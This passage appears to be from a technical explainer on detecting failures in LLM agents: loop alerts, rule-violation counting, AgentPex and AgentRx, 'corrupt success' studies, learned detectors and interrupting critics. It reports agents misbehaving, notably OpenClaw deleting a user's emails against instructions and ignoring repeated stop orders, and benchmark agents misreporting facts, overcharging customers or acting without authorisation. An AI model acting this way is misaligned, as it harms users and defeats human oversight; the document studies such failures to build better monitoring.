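The agent switched to something else after 80 of the 164 alerts about identical calls. In 60 of those 80 cases, it later repeated itself in the same task, so only 20 alerts (12%) preceded a lasting change.

Even these figures may overstate how well the messages work, because agents sometimes stop repeating themselves without one. In a small pilot study, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row on three occasions, and each time it moved on without receiving a message.

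The messages made little difference to how many bugs the agents fixed. Agents without them fixed 101 of 270, and agents with them fixed between 99 and 105, depending on the kind of message. Agents given a plain reminder fixed the most bugs and had the highest overall rate of useful responses. The reminder did better than advice that a second model wrote for the situation, although four extra fixes could easily be chance.

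Chen and colleagues also tried several responses to looping on the untrained Qwen3-8B. With a reminder, 58.7% of its runs still looped, compared with 57.3% without one. They then had the harness block repeated calls and return the earlier result with a warning. This kept most repeated calls from running, but the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before, and took nearly as many steps.

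Neither study compared a reminder with a plain step limit. The closest test ended the run as soon as a detector judged the agent to be stuck. This saved about two steps per task but lowered the share of tasks solved from 25.1% to 21.7%, presumably because some stuck agents would have recovered. The difference is only about ten tasks in 300, so it is weak evidence.

Unlike a reminder, a step limit stops a loop even when no detector has caught it, and it can report an error when the run would otherwise fail silently. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents raises an exception when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. But an agent can waste every step up to the limit, and the right limit depends on the job. In *TIDE*, success levelled off after about 15 steps in the shopping tasks and about 60 in the household ones. A limit of 15 would cut off many good runs in the household tasks, while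 a limit of 60 would let a stuck shopping agent run about 45 steps too long. It makes sense to set a generous limit as a backstop and use a loop detector to find problems earlier.

### When repetition is legitimate

Good agents repeat themselves too. An agent that has started a long job may ask for its status every minute and get "running" several times before it gets "done". A coding agent should run the same tests again after each change. These cases, and some real loops, come out differently under the three exact rules:

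| What the agent does | DeLoop's definition | *TIDE*'s loop ratio | Three identical calls in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a job's status and gets "running", "running", "done" | Counts the second "running" | Counts the second "running" if nothing else visible has changed | Raises an alert at the third call, which returned "done" |
| Edits the code, reruns the tests and gets the same failure | Counts the rerun if the output is identical | Does not count it, because the code has changed | Raises no alert, because of the edit in between |
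| Rewords a search and gets the same pages | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Refunds the wrong charge for a different customer each time | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

In the second row, the identical failure is useful because the agent learns from it that the edit did not work. DeLoop's definition does not depend on whether anything changed between the two calls.

Looser rules would catch the reworded search but produce more false alarms. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments. When the agent had its full history, near-duplicates were more common in the tasks it solved than in those it failed, so an alarm on them would often interrupt useful exploration. Even training on exact repeats reduced repeated calls that returned something new, from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%, although useless ones fell much further,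 from 24.9% to 2.5%.

One way to reduce false alarms is to check whether the agent has changed anything since the last attempt. ToolPulse does this for errors by raising an alert if the same tool fails in the same way twice and the agent has not modified the program or its environment in between. The judge found 42 of these 154 alerts (27%) unjustified, compared with 38% and 40% for the two patterns of similar actions. The agents also responded better to these alerts, stopping after 100 of the 110 justified ones.

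Developers can also write exceptions for particular situations. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for duplicate steps in coding runs that exempts purposeful repetition, such as an intended rerun of a test. On 200 human-annotated runs, its precision was 0.86 and its recall was 0.85. The researchers had tuned their detectors on some of these runs, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones. For a shop's agent, the exceptions might include repeated checks on whether a bank has confirmed a payment.

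### Wrong actions that never repeat exactly

Exceptions can make a detector raise fewer alarms, but they can't help it find the failure in the last row of the table. Suppose the refund agent works through a queue of double charges and refunds the wrong item for each customer. Every call contains a new charge number and every reply a new confirmation, so there is no repeat under DeLoop's definition. Every refund also leaves the database in a new state, so the loop ratio is zero. By both measures, the agent is making steady progress. A detector that compares content might detect that the confirmations are similar, but confirmations for correct refunds would be similar too.

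## Detecting a wrong action that succeeds again and again

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, posted that the AI agent OpenClaw had deleted her email inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can manage email, calendars and bookings. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported the incident in Fortune the same day. Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, then gave it her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

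Yue says this happened because the real inbox was too big. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the harness compresses it, a step called *compaction*. Yue says her instruction got lost during compaction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and had not worked out whether she had missed one. All the accounts depend on her posts, but they differ on the scale. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reports hundreds of emails.

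In a chat screenshot that Willison (2026) describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then told it three times over the next three minutes to stop. It kept running commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She ran to the computer and shut the agent down there. The agent later apologised and saved a rule to its memory that it must get explicit approval first. That rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but it is still text that the model has to read and follow.

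A loop detector would probably have found little to report, because each deletion removes a different message. But every deletion broke the same rule.

### Counting violations by rule

To catch such a failure, a developer can write rules for what makes an action wrong and have a program check each action against them. The program can count violations by tool and rule instead of by identical call. For Yue's inbox, the rule could be that the agent may delete an email only if the user has approved a list containing it. The program stores the rule outside the conversation, so compaction cannot remove it.

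Suppose the online shop requires a manager's approval for any refund over $100. Its agent makes 200 refunds, and the payment system accepts them all, but 30 of them exceed $100 and have no approval. The program works like this:

```
after each tool call:
    for each rule that applies to this tool:
        if the call breaks the rule:
            violations[tool, rule] += 1
            if violations[tool, rule] == 3:
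                raise an alarm
```

The choice of what to count decides whether the alarm is any use:

| What the program counts | Count after 200 refunds | When a limit of three raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls with identical results | 200 different calls, once each | Never |
| All calls to the refund tool | 200 | At the third refund, even if all three are correct |
| Refunds that break the approval rule | 30 | At the third violation |

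If the 30 violations fall at random among the 200 refunds, the third comes on average at about refund 19 or 20 (3 × 201 ÷ 31 ≈ 19.5). An alarm that stops the agent at the third violation prevents the other 27.

The shop has no reason to wait for three violations when the rule is this exact. The program can compare the amount with the limit, look for an approval, and block the first bad refund. Counting is more useful when the check can be wrong, for example when an LLM judge decides whether a customer agreed to a charge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good refunds, the chance of three or more false flags is about 0.1% in a batch of 20 good refunds, but about 32% in a batch of 200. The program should therefore count violations over a recent stretch of the agent's work rather than its whole history.

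Protection against duplicate writes does not help here. Many payment systems let a program attach a unique key to each request. If the same key arrives twice, perhaps because a timeout led to a retry, the system returns the first result instead of paying again. The 30 refunds go to different customers under different keys, so the system correctly treats them as 30 separate payments.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) concludes that fixed checks help only under three conditions: a program can decide from the records whether an action breaks the rule, the tool would otherwise allow it, and the agent's work includes cases where the agent might break the rule. The refund limit meets all three. The paper adds that blocking a forbidden change can raise the share of tasks completed, because the change would have left the records wrong.

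### Rules about totals

A program that checks each action separately can miss a violation of a limit on their total. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), an agent may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and up to $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Similarly, the shop's agent could get around the refund limit by paying a $180 refund in two halves. To catch that, the program has to add up the refunds for each order or customer.

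*RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps such totals. The monitor intercepts each tool call before the call runs and checks what the totals would be afterwards. If the call would break an explicit limit, the monitor blocks it and returns a message naming the rule that applies. The system also has softer thresholds for unusual amounts of activity. When a call would cross one, the monitor prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half so that it doesn't interrupt again at the same level.

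The softer thresholds would do little about a persistent mistake. If the first were 20 refunds and the later ones were 30, 45, about 68, 101 and 152, the monitor would interrupt only six times in 200 refunds, and each time it would leave the decision to the model that was making the mistake.

### Taking the rules from the agent's instructions

Most companies have already written many of their rules into the agent's standing instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which extracts these rules. A language model reads the instructions and the tool descriptions and lists only explicit rules, such as "make one tool call at a time". It also predicts from the task which steps the agent should take and how the records should look at the end. LLM judges then score the trace against each set of rules from 0 to 100.

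In one example, an airline customer with seven reservations suspected that she had booked some by mistake. The agent found the conflicts and cancelled two flights at her request, and the run passed the state check. AgentPex gave the run a score of 85. Two of AgentPex's rule sets for this agent contained 68 and 36 rules, and the agent broke several. It wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, remarked that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and did not look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

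Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 tau2-bench traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all now old models. GPT-5 mini extracted the rules and judged the traces. People checked small samples from the telecom tasks:

| What people checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 evaluations that reported violations | No false alarms |
| 10 extracted rules | 9 fully matched the instructions, and 1 left out a condition |
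| 10 passages from the instructions | The extracted rules covered 9 |

These samples are too small to show that false alarms are rare. Finding no false alarms in 13 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 21%.

AgentPex is weak at finding failed tasks. The researchers tested one of its scores, which measures how well the agent's responses follow the rules. Runs that failed the state check averaged 56.9 and runs that passed averaged 70.2. The score's AUROC was 0.68, and a cut-off of 65 flagged 48% of the failed runs. Sharma and colleagues explain that a trace does not always reveal a wrong record. An agent can also follow all the rules about tone and confirmation and still change the wrong booking.

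The tool is better at showing *how* agents misbehave. The three models passed the state check at similar rates, between 37.5% and 41.4%, in a set of runs that the researchers had selected to include many failures. But only o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. Checking 10,000 runs would cost roughly $190, or about two cents per run.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

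AgentPex can score any finished run. AgentRx (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) starts with a run that has already failed and looks for the *critical failure*, the first mistake from which the agent never recovers. People ask for this kind of information after an incident like Yue's. At a technology fair in Barcelona the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford called for audits that trace what an agent did from start to finish (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

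AgentRx works in four steps:

1. It converts the logs into a common format.
2. A language model writes constraints from the tool descriptions and, where one exists, the company's policy. It can add more as it goes through the run, based on what has happened so far.
3. Each constraint has a *guard*, which says when it applies, and an *assertion*, which says what must then be true. If the guard is false at a step, the program skips the constraint. Otherwise it records whether the step satisfies or violates it, with the evidence. Code checks exact conditions, and a language model checks the rest.
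4. An LLM judge reads the trace and the list of violations, then chooses the critical step and one of nine causes.

For the refund limit, the guard would be "this step calls the refund tool" and the assertion would be "the amount is at most $100, or the records contain an approval". In an example from the paper, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counted the options in the tool's reply and compared that count with the agent's claim.

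Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced the first release with 115 failed runs that people had annotated by hand. The current version has 170, which took annotators 62.5 hours. This table gives the share of runs in which the judge chose exactly the right step:

| Source of the failed runs | Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Judge with violations and a checklist of causes | Best setting tested |
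|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-bench, retail service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Flash, cloud incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| Two earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The score on Flash is high largely because the runs are short. A random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. The constraints did not help on Flash, where the best result came from the checklist without any violations.

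The published improvements look larger because they use different comparisons. The paper's abstract gives a 75% improvement over earlier work, and Microsoft's announcement of the first release gives 23.6 percentage points over prompting methods. The best settings gain between 2 and 13 points over the same judge without AgentRx's evidence. Even in its cheaper mode, AgentRx costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

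Some of AgentRx's mistakes come from real violations that did not cause the failure. In one Magentic-One run, the agent in charge wrongly believed that a PDF had downloaded and planned the rest of its work around the file. AgentRx identified the cause as a safety filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51. In a Flash run, a database query failed because of a connection problem, but most of the recorded violations concerned how the agent had written the query and pointed to the wrong cause.

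AgentRx's accuracy also doesn't measure how well it works on runs that nobody knows have failed. The shop would have to discover the 30 refunds before it could ask where the agent went wrong. But the shop can check the constraints without knowing whether a run failed, so it could check them on every trace and count the violations.

### The right result through a broken procedure

An agent can also break a rule in a run that passes its state check. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this *corrupt success*. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* points out that no run can be both a corrupt success and a false success, because a false success fails the state check.

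Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. A GPT-5 judge read the transcripts and scored each run 1 or 0 on each of six conditions. The agent had to follow the policy, describe the policy correctly, do what it said it had done, report data correctly, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. The researchers multiplied these scores by the benchmark's own pass or fail, so a single 0 turned a success into a failure.

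| Model and service | Passed the benchmark | Passed without a violation | Successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark but lower when violations counted as failures. GPT-5 passed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but it passed only 24% in all four without any violations.

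A state check misses these cases because the records don't include what the customer heard or agreed to. In one airline run, a customer wanted to upgrade from basic economy to economy. The Mistral agent told him this would cost $69, and he agreed. When the agent made the upgrade, the system took $209 from his gift card, about three times what he had agreed to pay. The task required exactly that upgrade and that gift card, so the database was correct.

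The agent's important mistake was estimating the new fare at $200 without looking it up, when the fare was actually $340. Cao and colleagues say instead that the agent obtained his consent by understating the original fare, as $131 instead of $161. But a lower original fare makes an upgrade look more expensive, and the system's charge of $209 is consistent with an original fare of $131 ($340 − $131 = $209).

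In other runs the harm would come later. A Kimi agent rebooked a traveller correctly but told him that one of the flights left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 11 p.m. A GPT-5 agent looked up a customer who claimed Gold membership and saw that her membership was "regular". It then transferred her to an employee and wrote in a note that she was a Gold member. The database had not changed, so the run passed, but an employee who trusted the note might pay her compensation she was not entitled to.

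One of Kimi's mistakes also recurred with different customers. The agent offered to put a refund on a travel certificate, the booking system rejected the certificate, and the agent used the customer's gift card without asking again. It did this with a $2,580 refund for one customer and a $414 refund for another. The two calls had no details in common, but both would count as violations of a rule that the agent may use only the payment method the customer confirmed.

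The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 95% of them. This review did not measure how many violations the judge missed. The judge was GPT-5, which also judged its own runs and got the best results. Reviewing only the flagged runs cannot show whether it missed more of its own violations than other models'.

The simulation also caused some of the violations. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, leaving the agent no turn to carry it out. In one such run, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered a new booking instead. The run passed only because the conversation ended before the agent could book. If the agent had made the booking, which its policy allowed, the benchmark would have counted the change to the database as a failure.

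### Are the violations harmful?

Some rule violations do no damage. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect tau2-bench score. But across all of that model's runs, 449 of the 723 violations were messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call, and another 11 were calculations the agent did without the required calculator. Sharma and colleagues ask whether skipping the calculator is even a fault if the answer is right, since it saves time. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all violations as equally serious.

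The two percentages therefore do not measure how often agents harm customers. Studies with narrower definitions find fewer problems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted only changes that the user had not authorised, in 2,211 runs of office tasks by 11 models. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% contained such a change. Excluding tasks with ambiguous instructions reduced the share to 4.1%.

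Newer models still break important rules. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those (28%). In 164 runs the agent lacked a necessary permission, and the rule that agents broke most often protects the patient's privacy. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of those. GPT-5.6 Terra broke a rule in 14% of its successful runs. The share of successful runs with a broken rule rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest.

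A violation may also be harmless only by luck. If an agent skips the identity check and the caller is the real customer, the records are still correct. The shop has the rule to stop rare impostors, so a test in which every customer is genuine will never show the damage that skipping the check can cause.

Counting by rule makes both kinds easier to handle. A single total for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would consist mostly of combined messages, which appeared in 128 of its 140 runs, so developers would soon ignore the alarm. With a separate count for each rule, the company can turn off the alarm for combined messages and set the alarm for skipped identity checks to go off at the first case.

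However, low counts don't prove the work is correct. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks traces against formal rules about the order of steps, found that on some kinds of task, agents mostly followed the procedure but still gave wrong answers. Large models also gave right answers without doing the steps that should have produced them.

### Errors that no rule foresaw

The agent that refunded the jacket instead of the boots broke no written rule, and its $60 refund was below the approval limit. To find mistakes like this, somebody has to read a random sample of finished runs, including those that triggered no alert.

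The necessary sample is smaller than many people expect. If a share *p* of actions is wrong, a randomly chosen action is correct with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that a sample of *n* actions contains at least one wrong one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of actions are wrong, a sample of 59 gives 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%. Rarer errors need larger samples:

| Share of actions that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
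|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For rare errors, the required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. It hardly depends on how much work the agent has done, so a sample of 59 is enough for 5,000 refunds or 5 million.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who notices only four in five would need 74 actions instead of 59. To recognise the jacket refund as an error, the reviewer must also see the customer's email and the list of charges. If all 59 actions are correct, the shop has good evidence that the error rate is below about 5%, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

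### When the errors cluster

Agents' errors often cluster. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start of a run may get everything in that run wrong, as Yue's agent did after it lost her instructions. This clustering matters a great deal if the reviewer picks a few runs and reads each one in full, but not if the reviewer picks individual actions at random from all the work.

Suppose an agent makes 20 refunds in each of 1,000 runs, and 1,000 of the 20,000 refunds are wrong. The errors might be scattered at random, or they might fill 50 runs completely. The chance of finding at least one is then:

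| What the reviewer reads | Errors scattered at random | Errors fill 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 refunds in each of 3 random runs | 95% | 14% |
| One refund from each of 59 random runs | 95% | 95% |

Both reviews cover about 60 refunds. But when errors fill whole runs, reading three runs gives a sample of only three. Taking one refund from each of many runs avoids this. If the reviewer finds an error, it makes sense to read the rest of that run, because it may contain 19 more.

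Errors can also cluster in one kind of request, like the hotel booking that an agent changed without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. If such requests make up 2% of an agent's work and it gets 75% of them wrong, only 1.5% of all its actions are wrong. A random sample of 59 actions would include a wrong one just 59% of the time, while a sample of three requests of that kind would include one 98% of the time. A company can therefore group the work by type of request and review a few requests of each type, with extra reviews after a change to the model or the policy.

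Each error an audit finds can become a new rule. For the jacket, the rule could be that when a customer reports a double charge, the agent may refund only a charge that has a duplicate. The shop can run this rule over its stored traces to find earlier refunds with the same mistake, and add the rule to the live count.

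## Detectors that learn from past runs, and acting on their alarms

A program can check a rule only after somebody has written it. A company with thousands of stored runs could instead train a detector to recognise the bad ones, as Advani did with word-frequency classifiers for false success. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, trained detectors on numbers that describe the shape of a run, such as how many steps it took. They list five kinds of failure but labelled only some of them:

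| Failure | What happens | Labelled in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The agent chooses a tool or another agent that is irrelevant to the request | Yes |
| Cycles | The agent keeps calling the same tools or agents as it revises its plan | Yes |
| Missing details | The final answer leaves out something the user asked for | No |
| Tool failure | A tool fails, hits a usage limit or returns something unexpected | Only if the trace records an error |
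| Lost context | An agent or tool does not receive information it needs | No |

The traces came from two systems of cooperating agents. A stock-market assistant produced 4,725 traces by answering 525 questions with each combination of three styles of standing instructions and three models. (The paper gives the total as 4,275, but its counts of normal and anomalous traces add up to 4,725.) A research and writing assistant produced another 894 traces.

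The researchers turned each trace into 16 features covering the number of tokens, the time taken, the path through agents and tools, the prompts and the model. These features leave out most of the trace's content. If the refund agent lists the charges, refunds one and writes to the customer, the path features are the same whether it refunded the boots or the jacket.

To label the traces, experts wrote the expected path for each question. A script then marked a trace as anomalous if it left that path, if any agent or tool ran more than once, or if the trace contained an error status. The repeat rule is very strict. It flagged cycles in 31% of the stock-market traces, while George and colleagues found harmful cycles in under 4% of traces from an assistant of the same design.

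| Detector | What it learns from | Accuracy, stock market | Accuracy, research and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | Labelled normal and anomalous runs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD, a boundary around normal runs | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| K-means, which groups similar runs and flags small or sparse groups | Runs without labels | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Calling every run anomalous | Nothing | 62% | 64% |

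### What 98% accuracy means

The script labelled the runs by their paths, and the features that most influenced the detectors, such as the number of tool calls and the number of different steps, also describe the path. If a run made more tool calls than the number of different tools it used, it must have called some tool more than once, which is enough for the script to label it anomalous. The detectors could therefore score well partly by relearning the script's rule. Runs with an error status don't need a learned detector either, because a program can read the status directly.

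The remaining runs, which drift without repeating a step or raising an error, were hard to detect. XGBoost and SVDD missed the same 13 of the 438 anomalous stock-market runs in the test. Pathak and colleagues found that some anomalous runs took short, wrong paths that looked much like normal ones. A company would most need a detector for these runs, since nothing else would flag them.

The training and test runs also came from the same applications. Each stock-market question produced nine traces, and 70% of all traces went into training. If the researchers split the traces at random, an average of between five and six of the other eight traces for a test question would have been in the training data. A detector could then learn which questions usually lead to failed runs. The 98% is a fair estimate for more runs of the same assistant on similar questions, but not for a new assistant or a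 new model.

A change of model alone can make a detector nearly useless. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) calibrated a different kind of monitor on healthy runs of an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B. On runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools, the monitor's AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Recalibrating it on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

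### A hard task or a bad run

A detector can also get a high score by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bug-fixing tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A detector could score well here by ignoring the runs and giving every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9.

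The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task and tie, which counts as half. The detector gets the last pair wrong:

AUROC = (81 + 18 × ½) ÷ 100 = 0.90

On 80,036 real coding runs, a detector that scored each run by how often the same model failed the same task reached an AUROC of 0.945. It cannot tell which attempts at a given task will fail, because it doesn't read the run. Early monitors that read the run scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when the researchers compared only attempts by the same model at the same task. In replays of recorded runs with a fixed token budget, stopping suspicious runs early began to help only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Evidence from the run itself was stronger later in the run and with weaker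 models.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, reached a similar result with seven models on SWE-bench Verified. A difficulty score based on how many other models failed a task had an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that used the first 20 steps of a run scored about 0.62 and added nothing measurable once the difficulty and the model were known.

The right response to a failure depends on its cause. A retry may fix a bad run, a stronger model may solve a task that was too hard for a weaker one, and a task that is too hard for all the models should go to a person. In a small study of repeated runs by two older Llama models, differences between runs of the same model on the same task accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. Retrying could therefore fix many failures, but the alarms did little to identify which ones.

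### Always blaming the last step

Some detectors also name the step where a run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how well a rule could do this without reading the run at all. They used customer-service tasks from tau-bench and located each failure by replay:

1. A program applies the correct actions to a fresh database, which gives the target records.
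2. It checks, after each change the agent made, whether the correct actions could still produce those records.
3. The first change after which they cannot is the *decisive step*.

Refunding the jacket would be a decisive step, because the correct refund for the boots would not undo it. If the agent instead lists the charges and hands the case over, the right result is still possible. Naagarajan and Streif call this an *omission*. It has no decisive step, so by convention they label the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run.

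Of 596 failures by agents built on Llama 3.1 8B, only 66 (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could verify. Most of the labels therefore reflect the convention, and always naming the last step scores very well:

| Failed runs | Always naming the last step | Best method in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, airline | 67% | 31% |
| Llama 8B, airline | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 8B, retail | 96% | 12% |
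| Qwen 7B, airline | 15% | 32% |

The Qwen agent more often failed by making a harmful change partway through, so the last step was seldom the decisive one. Among failures with a verified decisive step, picking the last step did little better than chance.

The same convention can lower an LLM judge's score. One judge named the labelled step in 41% of the Llama 8B airline runs, because judges tend to look for an early root cause. When its instructions explained that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up, its score rose to 85%, still three points below the rule that picks a step without reading the run.

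Naagarajan and Streif therefore subtract the accuracy of the best such rule from a method's score. Some published methods still do well on this measure. On one part of Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, the best published system identifies the right step 51.6% of the time, compared with 15.9% for always choosing the first step. The same comparison would show how much of AgentRx's accuracy comes from reading the run.

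Simple rules are also competitive at deciding *whether* a run failed. This test used 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| A version of George and colleagues' hybrid cycle detector | 0.67 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.55 |
| LLM judge (Mistral 24B) | 0.43 |
| The model's internal states | 0.79 |

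The last detector measures how far the numbers inside the agent's model are from those in successful runs. It requires access to the model's internals, which a company using a closed model through an API doesn't have. Its AUROC was 0.62 on failures in which no tool had returned an error.

Even the best of these detectors would raise mostly false alarms, because failures are usually much rarer in practice than in this test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector flags 10% of the good ones. At the precision in the paper, it would catch about 32 failures and raise 95 false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs failed, it would catch about six and raise 99 false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to rank runs for human review.

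### Rescuing bad runs and disrupting good ones

False alarms do more damage if each one interrupts the agent. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not trained on. When the critic predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested four setups, using each response with the critic's raw probabilities and again with recalibrated ones.

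| Agent and task | Success without the critic | Success with the best setup | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, factual questions (HotPotQA) | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B, factual questions | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, factual questions | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, general assistant tasks (GAIA) | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B, simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |

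An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without the critic, *r* the share of those that interruptions rescue, and *d* the share of successful runs that they disrupt. The success rate then changes by:

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*).

In one pass through 100 factual questions, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 without the critic. Interruptions rescued 7 of these and disrupted 11 of the 58 it would have answered correctly, for a net loss of four. The rescue rate *r* is therefore 7 ÷ 42, or about 17%, and the disruption rate *d* is 11 ÷ 58, or about 19%. At those rates, interrupting helps only if the agent fails more than 53% of the time. If it failed 80 of 100 questions, the same rates would mean about 13 rescues and 4 disruptions, a net gain of about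 nine.

The critic's high AUROC didn't prevent this, because AUROC measures how well the critic ranks cases, not how often it interrupts. The critic interrupted the agent three times, the maximum, on 78 of the same 100 questions. The agent would have answered 58 of the 100 correctly on its own, so it was interrupted three times on at least 36 of those. The AUROC may also partly measure task difficulty, because the 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks.

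In one example, the agent immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, the agent began searching, and the critic kept interrupting until the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of questions that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

Much of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. In one setup, Qwen-3-8B got 51% of the questions right with the critic and 49% when the harness interrupted equally often but at random. Perfect predictions would have added only 4 to 8 points, depending on the model. Letting each agent finish twice and always picking the better run would have added 7 to 11.

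Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* on about 50 tasks before turning on a critic. Their pilot on the household tasks gave an *r* of 12% and a *d* of 56%, so interruptions would help only if the agent failed more than about 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the critic did help. But the agent succeeded only about five times in each pass through the 50 tasks, so the estimate of *d* is very rough.

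### Why Sentry's interruptions helped

Interrupting agents worked much better in *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The system first checks whether the agent's next action is valid. If it isn't, Sentry shows the agent the required format and prompts it for a corrected action. If the action is valid, a language model checks the last five steps for signs of trouble, such as repetition or a claim that the tool results don't support.

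When Sentry finds a problem, it gives the agent a diagnosis and up to five lessons from earlier recoveries of the same kind. It then checks whether the agent recovers over the next ten steps, and saves a new lesson only if it does. Sentry never gives the agent the full collection of lessons, because advice for one kind of failure can mislead an agent that doesn't have that problem.

| Benchmark and measure | Agent alone | With Sentry | Without the check that help is needed |
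|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average reward from 0 to 1 | 0.170 | 0.468 | 0.136 |
| AppWorld, tests passed | 25.6% | 38.5% | 23.7% |
| SWE-bench Lite, issues solved | 20% | 30% | – |
| Mind2Web Replay, steps completed | 42.0% | 73.6% | – |

The formula explains part of the difference. The agent in Sentry's test used the small model Qwen3.5-9B and did badly alone, which left many runs to rescue and few to disrupt. But the formula can't explain all of it, because Vasudev and colleagues' critic also lowered Qwen-3-8B's success on the general assistant tasks, where the agent already failed 81% of the time. That test had only 30 tasks, so the loss could be chance, but it showed no sign of a large gain like Sentry's.

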